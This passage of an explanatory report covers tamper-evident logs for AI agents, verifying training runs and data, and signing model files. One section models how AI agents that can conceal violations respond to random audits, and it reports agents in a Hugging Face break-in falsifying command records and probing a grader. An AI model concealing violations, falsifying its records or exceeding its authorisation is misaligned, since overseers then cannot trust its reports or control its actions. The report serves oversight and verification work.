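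The service also has to log its registration policy and give auditors enough information to repeat its checks. If it changes the rules to shut out an issuer, the log will show the change. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that registration proves only that an issuer produced a statement, and that issuers can lie or register some statements and withhold others. To counter withholding, they say readers should reject any statement without a receipt from a service they trust. The client could insist on a receipt every morning and treat a missing one as a warning.

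Receipts don't rule out a split view. The standard requires services to show everyone the same log, but a receipt only has to contain an inclusion proof, and consistency proofs are optional. The standard also doesn't specify how auditors learn of changes or inform one another. Two auditors who each hold a valid receipt still need to compare log heads or use a witness to detect a split view.

Issuers can register a hash if the statement itself is too sensitive or too large to send, but the service's operator can still see who registered something and when. Birkholz and colleagues warn that the pattern of registrations could reveal the order in which a company built and signed its products. A law firm's registrations might reveal how busy its agent was on the night before a merger.

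### Microsoft's service

Microsoft runs a service of this kind, called the Signing Transparency Ledger, for software behind some of its own cloud services. When a build system signs new code, the ledger records the signature, the signer's identity and information about the build. Customers can use these entries to check that Microsoft publicly logged the code running in a service. The ledger does not record what AI agents do.

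The ledger runs in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that keeps code and data isolated from the people who administer the machine. The processor can also produce an attestation, signed evidence of the code it is running. Microsoft says the signing keys are created inside this environment and never leave it. The registration policy runs there too, so staff can't exempt any entry from the rules without breaking the hardware's protection.

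Microsoft's documentation describes two remaining risks. An attacker who defeats the hardware protection could create divergent branches of the ledger, which amounts to a split view. The other risk arises in disaster recovery, when the machines have failed and the operator starts a successor ledger from the saved history. A malicious operator could start it from an earlier point and drop the latest entries. Microsoft advises users to check attestations regularly, to watch for changes in the service's identity and to confirm that a successor still includes the entries for which they hold receipts, which is possible only if they keep their old receipts.

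Microsoft signs the code, runs the ledger and wrote this description of its safeguards. An outsider who doesn't want to rely on Microsoft's word has to trust AMD, which makes the processor, and trust that someone is doing the checks.

### Choosing a keeper

Storing a log's entries and holding its signed heads are separate jobs. An outsider who holds only the heads can detect a rewrite without seeing anything confidential, but can't restore an entry that the firm deletes. To do that, the outsider would need a full copy of the log, which includes the client's secrets. The table compares seven places to keep the full log.

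| Keeper | What outsiders must trust | Who can read the entries | Who can refuse an entry | If the keeper closes or loses its key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Its honesty about its own conduct | Its staff | The operator | Entries may vanish with the firm |
| Cloud provider | That it won't alter or delete entries to please its customer | Its staff, unless the operator encrypts the entries | The provider, for example by suspending the account | The operator must move the log in time |
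| Auditor | Its independence from the client who pays it | The auditor | The auditor | A new auditor must take over the copies |
| Regulator | Its security and its restraint in using the data | Officials, and perhaps courts | The regulator | A successor agency usually inherits the records |
| Industry body | That members won't protect one another | Its staff, and competitors if access is lax | The body, through its membership rules | Members must agree on a successor |
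| Public blockchain | That nobody controls enough of the network to rewrite it | Everyone, so operators should post only hashes | The computers that select transactions | The network continues, but the operator must prove that a new account is its own |
| Trusted hardware | The chip maker and the code on the chip | The code, and anyone with a decryption key | The code, or whoever can cut the connection | Keys inside the chip are lost, so a successor must take over |

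Current guidance leaves most of the work to operators. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes deployers, the organisations that put agents to use, responsible for configuring tamper-evidence and log protection. Where agents from several organisations work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep the agents' records coherent. This is practical because these organisations already have the data, but the records might also embarrass them.

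*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) is harsh on records held by such keepers. It grades an audit's independence by who the auditor is, which family of AI models the auditor uses and where the evidence comes from. In its mathematical model, an internal audit that relies on the provider's own logs and on the same family of AI models as the audited agent finds nothing in the worst case. This result follows from how the mathematical model scores self-reported evidence, not from observations of real audits. It seems too harsh for a firm that sends signed heads to outsiders every night, since the firm couldn't then change old entries unnoticed, though it could still falsify new ones. The paper also acknowledges that stronger evidence requires keeping more records for longer, and recommends making only the important ones tamper-evident.

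Moving the log to a cloud provider doesn't make it independent if the firm can still delete it from its own account. The provider also needs checking. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) expects auditors of companies that keep AI records on another company's platform to ask for a service organisation controls report, an outside accountant's assessment of that platform's safeguards. It also notes that when the software company Builder.ai collapsed in 2025, its customers had to migrate at their own expense.

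The law firm would probably do best to keep the entries itself, store an encrypted copy with a provider that won't let the firm delete it, and have several witnesses countersign the heads. The witnesses shouldn't share an interest, so an insurer and a university would be better than two of the firm's suppliers. A regulator that held every firm's full log would be harder for a firm to influence, but one break-in could expose every firm's clients.

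### Lost keys, stolen keys and closed logs

If a keeper loses its signing key, outsiders can still verify the old heads, because verification requires only the public key. The keeper needs a new key to sign further heads, and outsiders need evidence that the new key belongs to the same keeper. They should also check that the new log extends the last head they hold.

A stolen key is worse, because the thief can sign false heads. Birkholz and colleagues let a transparency service roll its log back to a point before the theft, then issue new receipts with a new key. A dishonest keeper could falsely claim a theft to drop an awkward entry. Outsiders holding heads or receipts from after the rollback point would still know that entries had disappeared, and could ask to see them.

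In *A Black Box for Agentic Processes*, a proposal for recording agents' actions, Brömme (2026) suggests threshold signatures, where several parties each hold a share of the signing key and a minimum number must cooperate to sign. If the firm, its insurer and its auditor each held a share and any two could sign, the firm couldn't sign a rewritten log alone, and if one share were lost, the other two parties could still sign. Brömme cautions that this depends on the parties being independent and on having a plan for recovering lost shares.

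Keepers also close logs on purpose. In January 2026, Valsorda took a certificate log offline and left its archive as a torrent, a set of files that volunteers share between their computers (*Sunsetting Tuscolo2025h2*, 2026). Ayer pointed out the same day that Chrome still listed the log as usable. A public archive suits certificates, which anyone may read. A firm closing an agent's log would need to give the entries to someone who could keep them confidential, and tell everyone who held one of the log's heads where the entries had gone.

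### Does the log need a blockchain?

Supporters of blockchains want evidence that doesn't depend on the operator or any other single keeper. Brömme's proposal puts hashes of important events, such as approvals and external tool calls, on a blockchain and leaves the contents in the company's own storage. Once the network has confirmed a hash, neither the agent nor the company can withdraw it, and an auditor can check it even if the company has closed. This would be useful to parties in different countries who can't agree on a witness.

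Brömme concedes that trusted timestamps, transparency logs or ledgers with restricted membership could provide similar properties, if users accept that these require a different kind of trust. He presents a design but reports no tests of its speed or security. Cost is one drawback of a blockchain. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that the fees fluctuate and call their own dollar figures illustrative.

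Another drawback is that a hash on a blockchain shows only that a record existed by the time the network confirmed it, which may be well after the event. When several agents submit hashes at once, their order on the chain may depend on fees and network traffic instead of on which agent acted first. In Brömme's design, separate software therefore numbers the events and links them by hash before anchoring them. An attacker who controls that software can anchor a harmless record in place of the real one.

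A blockchain doesn't rule out a split view either, because the firm could post the head of each version from a different account and later point each auditor to whichever one suited the firm. Auditors have to know in advance which account counts, just as they have to know which witness counts. A timestamp from a single authority has the same weakness, and the authority's statements aren't public, so a second head is harder to find. Witnesses address the problem most directly by refusing to countersign the second version. If a firm's client and insurer can agree on a few witnesses, a blockchain adds cost and delay for little benefit.

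### Why more audits may not help

*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) shows how it could backfire if an operator checks its agents more often to make up for weak records. This October 2026 working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its findings are theoretical results, not measurements of real agents.

In their model, an agent chooses between an authorised action and an unauthorised one. If it breaks the rules, it also chooses how much to conceal, for instance by rewriting a command history or using a part of the system with less logging. The provider sets the probability of an audit and the size of the sanction, which for an AI agent is a penalty in its training objective. In a simplified version, the agent's payoff from a violation is:

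```
payoff = g - c - p × q × S
```

Here g is the gain from the violation, c is the cost of concealing it, p is the probability of an audit, q is the probability that an audit detects the violation, and S is the sanction. The authorised action has a payoff of 0. Suppose g is 10 and S is 100. For an open violation, c is 0 and q is 80%, while concealment raises c to 4 and lowers q to 20%.

| Audit probability | Payoff if open | Payoff if concealed | Best choice for the agent | Chance of catching a violation |
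|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6 | 5 | Violate openly | 4% |
| 10% | 2 | 4 | Violate and conceal | 2% |
| 35% | −18 | −1 | Follow the rules | No violation |

Doubling the audits from 5% to 10% halves the chance of catching the agent, because concealment becomes worthwhile. An overseer who sees fewer violations detected might wrongly conclude that the agent is behaving better. To deter the agent, the audit probability must be at least (g − c) / (qS) for both open and concealed violations. This threshold is 12.5 / S for an open violation (10 / 0.8 = 12.5) and 30 / S for a concealed one (6 / 0.2 = 30). The provider therefore has to audit at least 30% of the time if the sanction is 100, or 3% if it is 1,000.

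Now suppose the agent can erase all the evidence, but doing so lowers its payoff by 6. Then q is zero and the violation always brings a net gain of 4, whatever the sanction and however often the provider audits. Gans and Holden conclude that rare random audits can deter every type of agent only if the evidence survives concealment, the agent can't find out whether an audit is coming, and the sanction can exceed the loss of the task's reward. Otherwise the provider has to make violations less rewarding, for instance by giving credit for stopping, or make concealment harder.

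The case for independent custody follows from the first condition. If an outsider holds the log or its heads, the agent can't erase an old entry without leaving a trace, so q stays above zero for anything the log covers. An agent can still escape detection by taking an unlogged route. Gans and Holden say the same mechanisms apply to people. The argument may be stronger for the law firm, because no court can fine a firm more than it owns, so larger sanctions can't fully compensate for evidence the firm can destroy.

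Custody of the log alone would not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, according to Gans and Holden's analysis. Some agents learned to falsify a record of commands to show actions they hadn't taken, but the evidence of the main violation survived the tampering attempts that investigators observed. Gans and Holden blame the agents' incentives. The worst penalty the agents expected was disqualification from tasks, most of which no OpenAI model had ever solved, so an unauthorised attempt never left them worse off than stopping. The grader was also fixed in advance, which made it worthwhile for the agents to find out how it worked.

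## What can be proved about a training run and its data?

Suppose a novelist suspects that a company trained its language model on her book without permission. The company, the operator here, denies it and produces a log of the training run. Several witnesses countersigned the log's heads during the run, so the novelist can be confident that nobody has changed an entry since. She still can't tell whether the entries describe the run that produced the model.

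An auditor can check a training run by rerunning its steps. Rerunning all of them would take as much computation as the original run, so researchers have looked for less demanding checks. Some rerun only a small sample of the steps, and others use cryptography to prove that the operator carried out every step.

### What a training log commits to

A commitment is a published value that fixes hidden data, so the operator can reveal the data later but can't swap it for something else. A hash can serve as a commitment. To let an auditor repeat a run, the log needs to cover these items:

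| Item | What the log holds | What an auditor can check with it |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | The root of a Merkle tree over all the documents | Whether the declared data contains a given document |
| Data order | The documents in each batch, or the rule that selects them | Which data the operator claims to have used between two checkpoints |
| Code and settings | Hashes of the program, the model's design, the learning rate and the software versions | Whether a replay follows the same procedure |
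| Random seeds | The numbers that start each random-number generator | Whether the initial weights and the shuffling follow from them |
| Checkpoints | A hash of each saved state | Whether the operator hands over the checkpoint it logged |
| Final weights | A hash of the finished model | Whether a released model matches the end of the logged run |

If the declared data contains a billion documents, an inclusion proof for a novel needs about 30 hashes. To confirm the operator's claim that the novel is absent, an auditor needs access to all the documents and has to search their text, because a later edition, or a scan with one wrong character, has a different hash.

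A plain hash doesn't always hide the data. If the log held the hash of a short form with a few blanks, an outsider could hash every likely version and look for a match. Xu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing*, therefore add a random number to a model's weights before hashing them. Their system for pricing training data also builds a Merkle tree over the dataset and keeps a hash-chained record of training. They acknowledge that these measures establish the integrity of the records but don't prove that the training computation was correct.

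The operator could easily exploit that gap by training on its licensed documents plus the novel, but logging the root of the licensed documents alone. It could also fill the log with invented checkpoints, since any data has a valid hash. In both cases the whole chain would verify. To catch either, the auditor has to check that running the logged procedure on the logged data leads from one logged checkpoint to the next.

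### Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed an early method for doing this. They wanted to settle disputes over who had trained a model, for instance after a theft. Their method works as follows:

1. The operator saves checkpoints at regular intervals during training. For every step, it also records which data it used, a hash of that data and the settings.
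2. It encrypts this record so that only the auditor can read it, then signs and timestamps it. A thief therefore can't copy the record and claim to have published it first.
3. The auditor examines the initial weights. If the operator claims to have drawn them at random, a statistical test shows whether they look random. If they came from an earlier model, that model needs its own record.
4. The auditor measures how far the weights moved between neighbouring checkpoints and selects the largest moves in each pass through the data.
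5. For each selected move, the auditor loads the earlier checkpoint, replays the recorded steps and compares the result with the later checkpoint. The auditor accepts the segment if the distance between them is within a set tolerance.

Jia and colleagues chose the largest moves because a forger who takes shortcuts has to make large ones, which are unusual in honest training. The statistical test in step 3 was sensitive enough to reject the weights of one of their two image classifiers after a single training step, and those of the other after seven on average.

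The operator can keep its dataset private until an auditor asks for the data behind particular segments, but if training makes many passes through the data, these requests can reveal most of it. Jia and colleagues trained their models for 200 passes. If the auditor replays a random 1% of each pass, their formula implies that the auditor will see 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, of the dataset. An operator that makes only one pass, as is common with large text collections, would reveal 1%.

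Other researchers soon found ways to forge these records. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) summarises the attacks. A forger can pick initial weights that pass as random but are already close to the finished model. A forger can also construct artificial training data, or rearrange real data, so that each step pushes the weights in a chosen direction. The replay then succeeds because the steps do lead from one checkpoint to the next, even though the operator never trained the model that way.

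### Committing to the data order

Choi and colleagues set a stricter goal, Proof-of-Training-Data, which has to show which data produced the model and resist any computationally feasible forgery. Proof-of-Learning only had to stop forgers who spent less on computing than honest training would cost, since a thief who has to retrain the model gains nothing from stealing it. But an operator hiding a copyright violation might be willing to spend more.

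Their main defence takes away the operator's freedom to choose the initial weights and the order of the data. The operator hashes every document, joins the hashes and hashes the result to get a random seed:

```
seed = H( H(d_1) || H(d_2) || ... || H(d_n) || r )
```

Here d_1 to d_n are the documents, and r is a 32-bit number that the operator picks so that it can run several experiments on the same data. Public procedures then turn the seed into the initial weights and the order of the documents. An auditor who has only the hashes of the documents can repeat the computation to check the initial weights and the document order.

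Suppose the operator trained on a dataset that openly included the novel, and now wants a record showing the same model trained without it. Removing the novel changes the seed, which changes the initial weights and reshuffles the remaining data, so the real checkpoints no longer match the record. The operator could try to design replacement documents that lead to the same final weights. But it would need to know the model's weights at the point where each document is used, and every change to a document reshuffles the data again. Tying the seed to the data therefore blocks the known forgeries that depend on artificial or rearranged data. Choi and colleagues caution that it would not stop artificial documents that push the weights in the desired direction at any point in any run, though nobody knew how to make such documents.

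The auditor also has to check that the checkpoints came from training on the data in that order. Choi and colleagues found a way to test this with little computation. A language model predicts text best shortly after training on it, then partly forgets it, so each checkpoint should predict the most recent training data unusually well. They confirmed this on a model with 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up its weights), trained for 18,000 steps, and on published checkpoints of models with up to a billion parameters. Running their new tests on 1% of the data takes about 1.3% of the computing power of the original run, and the auditor can then replay any segment that looks suspicious.

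The method is much weaker against data that the operator never declared. The operator can compute the seed from its licensed documents, follow the resulting order and add the novel to one of the batches, and the seed and order would still pass. The auditor can't use the memory test to find undeclared text in general, because the auditor doesn't know what to look for. In this dispute the auditor suspects the novel, and could check whether the model's predictions of it improve suddenly from one checkpoint to the next, but the simulated attacks didn't cover that case.

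In those simulations, Choi and colleagues enlarged one of 18 segments, either by 50% with text of the same kind or by 5% with computer code. The weights moved noticeably further in the altered segment, and a replay confirmed the difference. The researchers say the method would miss modest additions to a few segments, so it can't yet detect copyright violations. The method also doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at tasks, because the operator can't commit to data that doesn't exist yet.

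### How many steps to replay

Replay can expose undeclared data because the declared data alone won't reproduce the next checkpoint. The chance of this depends on how many steps are false. If the auditor replays each step with probability p, and k steps are false, then

```
chance of catching at least one = 1 - (1 - p)^k
```

because each false step escapes with probability 1 − p, and all k have to escape. The table gives some results.

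| False steps | Replaying 1% of steps | Replaying 5% | Replaying 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | 99% | More than 99.9% |
| 500 | 99% | More than 99.9% | More than 99.9% |

Replaying 1% of a long training run would almost certainly catch an operator that used undeclared data throughout. It would be much less likely to catch one that used only the novelist's book. A novel of 100,000 words is roughly 130,000 tokens, the word fragments that a model processes, and each batch in Choi and colleagues' run held 491,520. Her whole book would fit into one step, so the chance of detection would be 1%. If the operator used it five times in five different steps, the chance would rise to only 5%. To have a 95% chance of catching a single false step, the auditor would have to replay 95% of the run, which takes almost as much compute as repeating all of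 it.

The formula also assumes that the operator can't predict which steps the auditor will replay, and that a replay always exposes a false step. The second assumption often fails, because replaying even an honestly logged step may not produce exactly the same result.

### Why replay is inexact

Computers store most of the numbers used in training with limited precision, so the order of addition can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps four digits and adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000, each 0.4 is lost to rounding and the total is 1,000. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1,000.8, which it rounds to 1,001. A graphics processor (GPU) splits long sums among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which they finish can vary from run to run. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so any differences carry forward.

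Jia and colleagues measured the effect on a small image classifier. They retrained it with the same initial weights, data order and settings, and expressed the difference as a share of the distance between two independently trained models. After one step the difference was 0.1%. After the complete run it was about 96%, so the honest replay ended almost as far from the original as an independently trained model would. Auditors therefore replay short segments, each starting from a saved checkpoint.

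Operators can also tell their software to use only deterministic operations, which always add numbers in the same order. For this classifier, that reduced the difference after a complete run to about 57%, but Jia and colleagues reported a large increase in computation and an accuracy loss of more than one percentage point. For a larger classifier, it didn't reduce the difference. Saving a checkpoint once per pass and replaying from there worked better, without slowing training or reducing accuracy. These results are from 2021, and newer hardware and software may behave differently.

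A tolerance lets honest runs pass, but it also gives a dishonest operator room to cheat. In *SciCheck*, Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far a replayed segment ended from the logged checkpoint, relative to how far the weights moved during the segment. For models whose operations didn't replay exactly, they had to set tolerances between 0.05 and 0.84. At 0.84, a replay could miss the logged checkpoint by 84% of the distance the weights moved and still pass. In one test, the forger had computed only the first 35 of a segment's 50 steps, but the auditor accepted the segment because the replay error of 0.58 was within the tolerance of 0.65.

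### SciCheck

*SciCheck* is meant for scientists who want to verify one another's models. The scientist who trains a model first posts a full description of the planned run, then records statistics at every training step and commits to the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the data) with a Merkle root. A second scientist audits the run by training a reference model from the same description, comparing the statistics, and then replaying ten randomly chosen segments of 50 steps each.

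Nguyen and colleagues tested this by training 2,700 models, including honest runs and three kinds of dishonest ones. In the dishonest runs, they corrupted the training labels, reversed part of the learning signal, or skipped some of the training and filled in the record with copied statistics. The full system rejected every run with corrupted labels or reversed signals. Only replay could detect skipped training, because the copied statistics looked just like honest ones.

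Here the auditor draws a fixed number of segments instead of replaying each step with a fixed probability. If a share s of the segments is false, the auditor catches at least one in n draws with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − s)^n. With ten draws, the auditor should miss at most 35% of runs that have 10% of their training missing. In the tests, the auditor missed between 31% and 49%, partly because the draws for one type of model were unlucky. Catching 95% of such runs would take 29 draws. If the scientist tampers with only one segment, the auditor catches it in ten draws 1.5% to 12% of the time, depending on the length of the run.

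Replaying the segments took less than 1.5 seconds, but the complete check took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as retraining the model, mainly because the auditor has to train a reference model. The models were tiny, with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters. Nguyen and colleagues did not build the ledger that would hold the commitments or test forgers who adapt to the check. They point out two gaps in the design. If the auditor announces the draws after each epoch, the scientist can safely fake everything after the last draw. Because nobody checks that the segments join into one continuous run, a scientist could also log one model's training and submit another model.

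### Training Witnesses

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, September 2026 preprint) moves the replay to the operator's own machines. Its software records every training step and replays about 1% of them during the run. The auditor later checks only the finished record and does not have to train anything. The paper uses "witnesses" to mean records of training, not the independent parties who countersign a log's heads.

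For each step, the software records a hash of the batch and short fingerprints of the model before and after the update. Saving a full checkpoint every time would be far too slow, so it computes a sketch of the weights by multiplying them by fixed random numbers and adding up the results. Suppose a row of the model has three weights, 2, 5 and 1, and the fixed numbers are 0.48, 0.6 and 0.64:

```
sketch = 0.48 × 2 + 0.6 × 5 + 0.64 × 1 = 4.6
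```

Changing any one weight changes the sketch. To keep it at 4.6, someone cheating has to change at least two weights, for example by raising the first from 2 to 7 and lowering the second from 5 to 1. With a sketch of 100 such sums per row, a hidden change must alter at least 101 weights in that row. The software hashes the sums and stores the result. Anyone who receives the final weights can compute the sketch again and look for its hash in the record.

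The software adds each step to a signed tape, a hash chain in which it signs each entry with a new key and then discards the key. After recording the state before and after a step, it computes a random-looking number from the hashes of those records. If the number falls in the lowest 1% of its range, the software issues a replay challenge, in which it reruns the step from the recorded state and compares the sketch, one randomly chosen weight and the whole optimizer state (a set of running averages that influences the next update). The operator learns which steps the software will replay only after committing to their results.

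Liu and Sharma also guard against an operator hiding a copy of the novel inside the training program, so that it never appears in a batch. The software extracts the compiled program for a training step, measures its size and uses that same program for replays. The step's only inputs are the weights, the optimizer state and the recorded batch. The auditor still has to examine the initial weights separately, because a model that learned the novel before the tape began would pass.

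The experiments used models with 100 million to about 2 billion parameters. On two NVIDIA H100 GPUs, recording and replay increased training time to at most 1.19 times normal and memory use to at most 1.11 times. The software limits the slowdown by doing some of its work while the GPUs exchange data. These figures come from training on 100 million tokens, far fewer than a full run would use for a model of 2 billion parameters.

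The replay also largely avoids inexact results because it uses the same machines as the training. At the start of a training run for a 100-million-parameter model, the results were bit-for-bit identical with and without the software.

In simulated attacks, the software detected substituted, added and removed data with near certainty at the amounts that earlier studies had found effective for poisoning a model (planting harmful behaviour through its training data). But Liu and Sharma spread the attacks evenly over the run, which creates many false steps. An operator that put the whole novel into one batch would still have a 99% chance of escaping detection.

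They also tried to change a trained model's behaviour on chosen texts while keeping its sketch the same, but every altered model they plotted failed the check. The mathematical guarantee is weaker than these results because it allows for a cheat who edits the weights directly and leaves the optimizer state correct. If such an edit changed 101 of 100 million weights without altering the sketch, only the check of one random weight could expose it. The chance of detection would be about one in a million if the step were replayed, and one in 100 million overall. Training on an undeclared book would normally alter the optimizer state too. A replay compares that state in full, so the usual 1% chance of detection per false step applies.

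### Inclusion and exclusion

The tape also contains hashes of every short sequence of consecutive tokens in each batch. The novelist could hash her book the same way and look for matches. Many matches would be strong evidence that the operator used her book, even if the batch contained only one chapter.

She would learn less from finding no matches. Liu and Sharma say the auditor must have access to the training data for the tape to expose a false claim that the operator withheld a text from training. Hashes of short passages match only exact copies, so a translation, a paraphrase or a copy with a stray character every few words would leave no match. Nobody can work backwards from the hashes to read what the operator used. An auditor who has the data can confirm that it produces the hashes on the tape and then search it for altered copies. An operator that keeps its data secret therefore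 can't easily prove that it didn't use the novel, even though matches could prove that it did.

### Trusting the program that writes the tape

All of this depends on the attestor, a program that runs on the operator's machines and holds the signing keys. If the operator could extract those keys, it could sign a tape for a run that never happened. Liu and Sharma therefore ship the attestor as deliberately scrambled code, meant to hide the keys even from someone who controls the computer. They call it an "engineering assumption" that the operator can't copy the attestor, imitate it or change it unnoticed.

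The evidence for this assumption is thin. Liu and Sharma asked an AI coding agent running Kimi K3 to produce a false tape that would pass the check, and it failed after eight hours. They did not commission a full professional security audit. A company that might lose a large copyright case could hire experts and give them months. The attestor also runs in the same Python program as the operator's code, and Liu and Sharma call their protection against interference there best-effort. Their formal proof assumes a stronger design, in which the attestor supplies a cryptographic proof of its own work, but they used scrambled code because it is faster.

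### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof lets an operator prove to an auditor that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. For training, the statement could be "these final weights result from running this procedure on the data with this root". The operator keeps its data and weights private, and the auditor doesn't have to trust a program on the operator's machines. However, the procedure has to be public, as *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out, and many companies regard it as a trade secret.

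To produce such a proof, the operator's software writes each training step as a very large set of equations, commits to every intermediate value, and then answers random challenges about them. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains the method most often used for the long sums in a neural network. Each round of challenges halves the number of terms, so a sum of about a billion terms takes 30 short rounds. A false total will almost certainly fail one of these rounds. The auditor can check the finished proof in seconds or less.

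*zkDL* (2023) introduced what it called the first zero-knowledge proof for deep learning training. More recent systems focus on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. With the method in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), an operator who uses a sample that the agreed rules exclude, skips or reorders updates, or changes the settings has only a negligible chance of passing verification. The public sees only hashes of the initial weights, final weights, data and rules, along with a few totals. Such a proof covers every step, so it detects even a single undeclared batch, which sampling can miss. Some older systems prove only randomly chosen steps, so the sampling formula applies to them too.

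The main obstacle is the cost of producing the proofs. Xia and colleagues collected these figures from the developers of each system:

| What the proof covers | Model size | Time to prove | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuning step (VeriLoRA) | 3–13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds | One 80 GB GPU |
| One fine-tuning step (VFT) | Not reported | 17–31 seconds | Two to four 80 GB GPUs |
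| A checkpoint's score on inputs that the auditor chose (zkLLMPoT) | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds | One 40 GB GPU |

The systems use different settings and security levels, so these times aren't directly comparable. VeriLoRA's proofs take about 1,000 times as long as the training steps. A fine-tuning job of 1,000 steps that normally finishes in two to four minutes would need 34 to 69 hours of proving. And these steps take relatively little computation to prove, because they adjust only a small set of added weights. The checkpoint proof takes the same amount of computation however long the training run was, but it shows how well a model performs, not which data produced it.

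Proofs are slow partly because they use exact whole-number arithmetic, while AI chips gain their speed from low-precision approximations. The software also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion parameters, it uses about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, and it can run on one GPU only because it processes the layers one at a time.

Xia and colleagues also list faster options that require other kinds of trust. An operator can train inside a trusted execution environment, like the one Microsoft uses for its ledger, if the auditor trusts the chip maker. Alternatively, several providers can run the same computation, and a referee can examine any step on which they disagree. This works as long as at least one provider is honest.

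Even a perfect proof covers only the run it describes. The operator could prove an honest run and then release a different model, so the novelist also needs a signed record linking the released model to the proved weights. Without that record, she has to try to determine from the released model's weights what it was trained on, which is much harder.

### Tests at frontier scale

Liu and Sharma describe their system as the first to attest the training of a language model with billions of parameters with practical overhead. Their largest model had 2.02 billion parameters. The fine-tuning proofs covered models of up to 13 billion parameters, but the reported figures are for single steps. None of these experiments involved a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, which may train for months on thousands of processors. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang argue in the title of a 2026 paper that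 zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible, but Liu and Sharma describe that work as a formal sketch that requires dedicated hardware.

Scale is also a problem for ordinary replay, because the auditor needs hardware that can reproduce part of the run. Few auditors could afford a frontier company's machines, and some companies use chips that nobody else can buy. Choi and colleagues suggest a workaround but haven't tested it. The auditor picks a segment and asks the operator to rerun it, saving checkpoints more often. The auditor then picks one of the resulting shorter segments and repeats the request, until the segment is small enough to replay independently.

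## How is a model version, and each change to it, tied to a signed record?

To link a released model to a logged training run, the novelist has to hash the released files and compare the result with a signed record of the model that the run produced. If the company converted or compressed the weights before release, the hashes will differ even though nobody cheated, so the company needs to sign a record of that step too.

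### Signing a folder of files

Most language models come as a folder that holds the weights in several parts, the settings and a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends a single signature for the whole folder. The publisher's software hashes every file and lists the results in a manifest:

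```
settings      8f21
tokenizer     03ce
weights 1     7ad9
weights 2     c450
```

The signing software can combine the hashes of a model's files into one root hash that identifies the whole model. It then signs the manifest, which lists the file hashes, and saves the signature in a separate file, so the same method works for every model format. A user's software checks the signature, hashes the downloaded files and compares each result with the manifest. If somebody replaced the second file of weights, that file's hash would not match the manifest, while the other three files' hashes still would.

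Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard format for these signatures, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) released in June 2025. Publishers can use ordinary keys and certificates, or they can use Sigstore, a free signing service that reduces the danger from stolen keys with certificates that expire quickly:

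1. The publisher logs in with an account, such as a company email address, and its software creates a new pair of keys.
2. Sigstore confirms the login and issues a certificate that ties the public key to that address for a few minutes.
3. The software signs the manifest and enters the signature in a public transparency log.
4. It saves the signature, the certificate and an inclusion proof in one file next to the model, then discards the private key.

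The publisher can watch the log for signatures that someone else made in its name, much as website owners watch for certificates they didn't request. If a publisher gave two customers different models under the same version number, the log would contain a signature for each.

### Who signs

According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. Users check these signatures with NVIDIA's own certificate, and the instructions don't include looking them up in a public log. IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 models on Hugging Face. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that Google and its partners have built the signing format into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

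Tools for signing models are still at an early stage. In May 2026, the latest version of the main software was Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), which its developers class as alpha. IBM's *Signature verification* page has users check that the signer was Granite.Preview@ibm.com. It calls signing "an experimental feature" and warns of changes that could break existing setups.

A signature identifies the publisher of the files, who may not have trained the model. A screenshot in NVIDIA's announcement shows a "signed" badge on Llama 3.1, which Meta trained. A user can confirm that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but has to trust NVIDIA's claim that they are Meta's.

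NVIDIA signs each model just before publishing it, after training, optimisation and packaging. If an employee altered the weights at any of these stages, NVIDIA would put a valid signature on the altered model. CoSAI therefore recommends signing as early as possible and again at publication. An auditor could then compare the two manifests and ask for a record of any step that explains the difference.

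### Claims about how a model was made

Publishers can also sign statements about a model's origins or its properties, such as a test score. In CoSAI's scheme, users first decide whose statements to trust, and they trust a signer less if that signer turns out to have lied. A signed false statement would be good evidence against the producer who made it, so CoSAI goes too far in saying that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability".

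Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026), in *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, set out what statements about training should contain. They use in-toto, an open format for signed statements about how software was made. Suppose the law firm downloads the model a1f0 and fine-tunes it on its own past summaries. Simplified, its statement might look like this:

```
subject:    fine-tuned model, root hash 6c3e
base model: a1f0
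data:       dataset root 5e17
code:       program version 2b90
settings:   hash d3c6
signer:     the firm's training server
```

Because the subject is a hash, nobody can move the statement to another model without detection. The other lines could still be false. This table separates what a signature proves from what the signer only claims.

| Signed claim | Does the signature settle it? | How a user could check it |
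|---|---|---|
| "We released these files" | Yes, if the key is the publisher's | Hash the files |
| "We trained it on dataset 5e17" | No | Replay part of the training or ask for a cryptographic proof |
| "It scored 87% on this test" | No | Run the test on the same files |
| "Our scan found no malicious code" | No | Repeat the scan |

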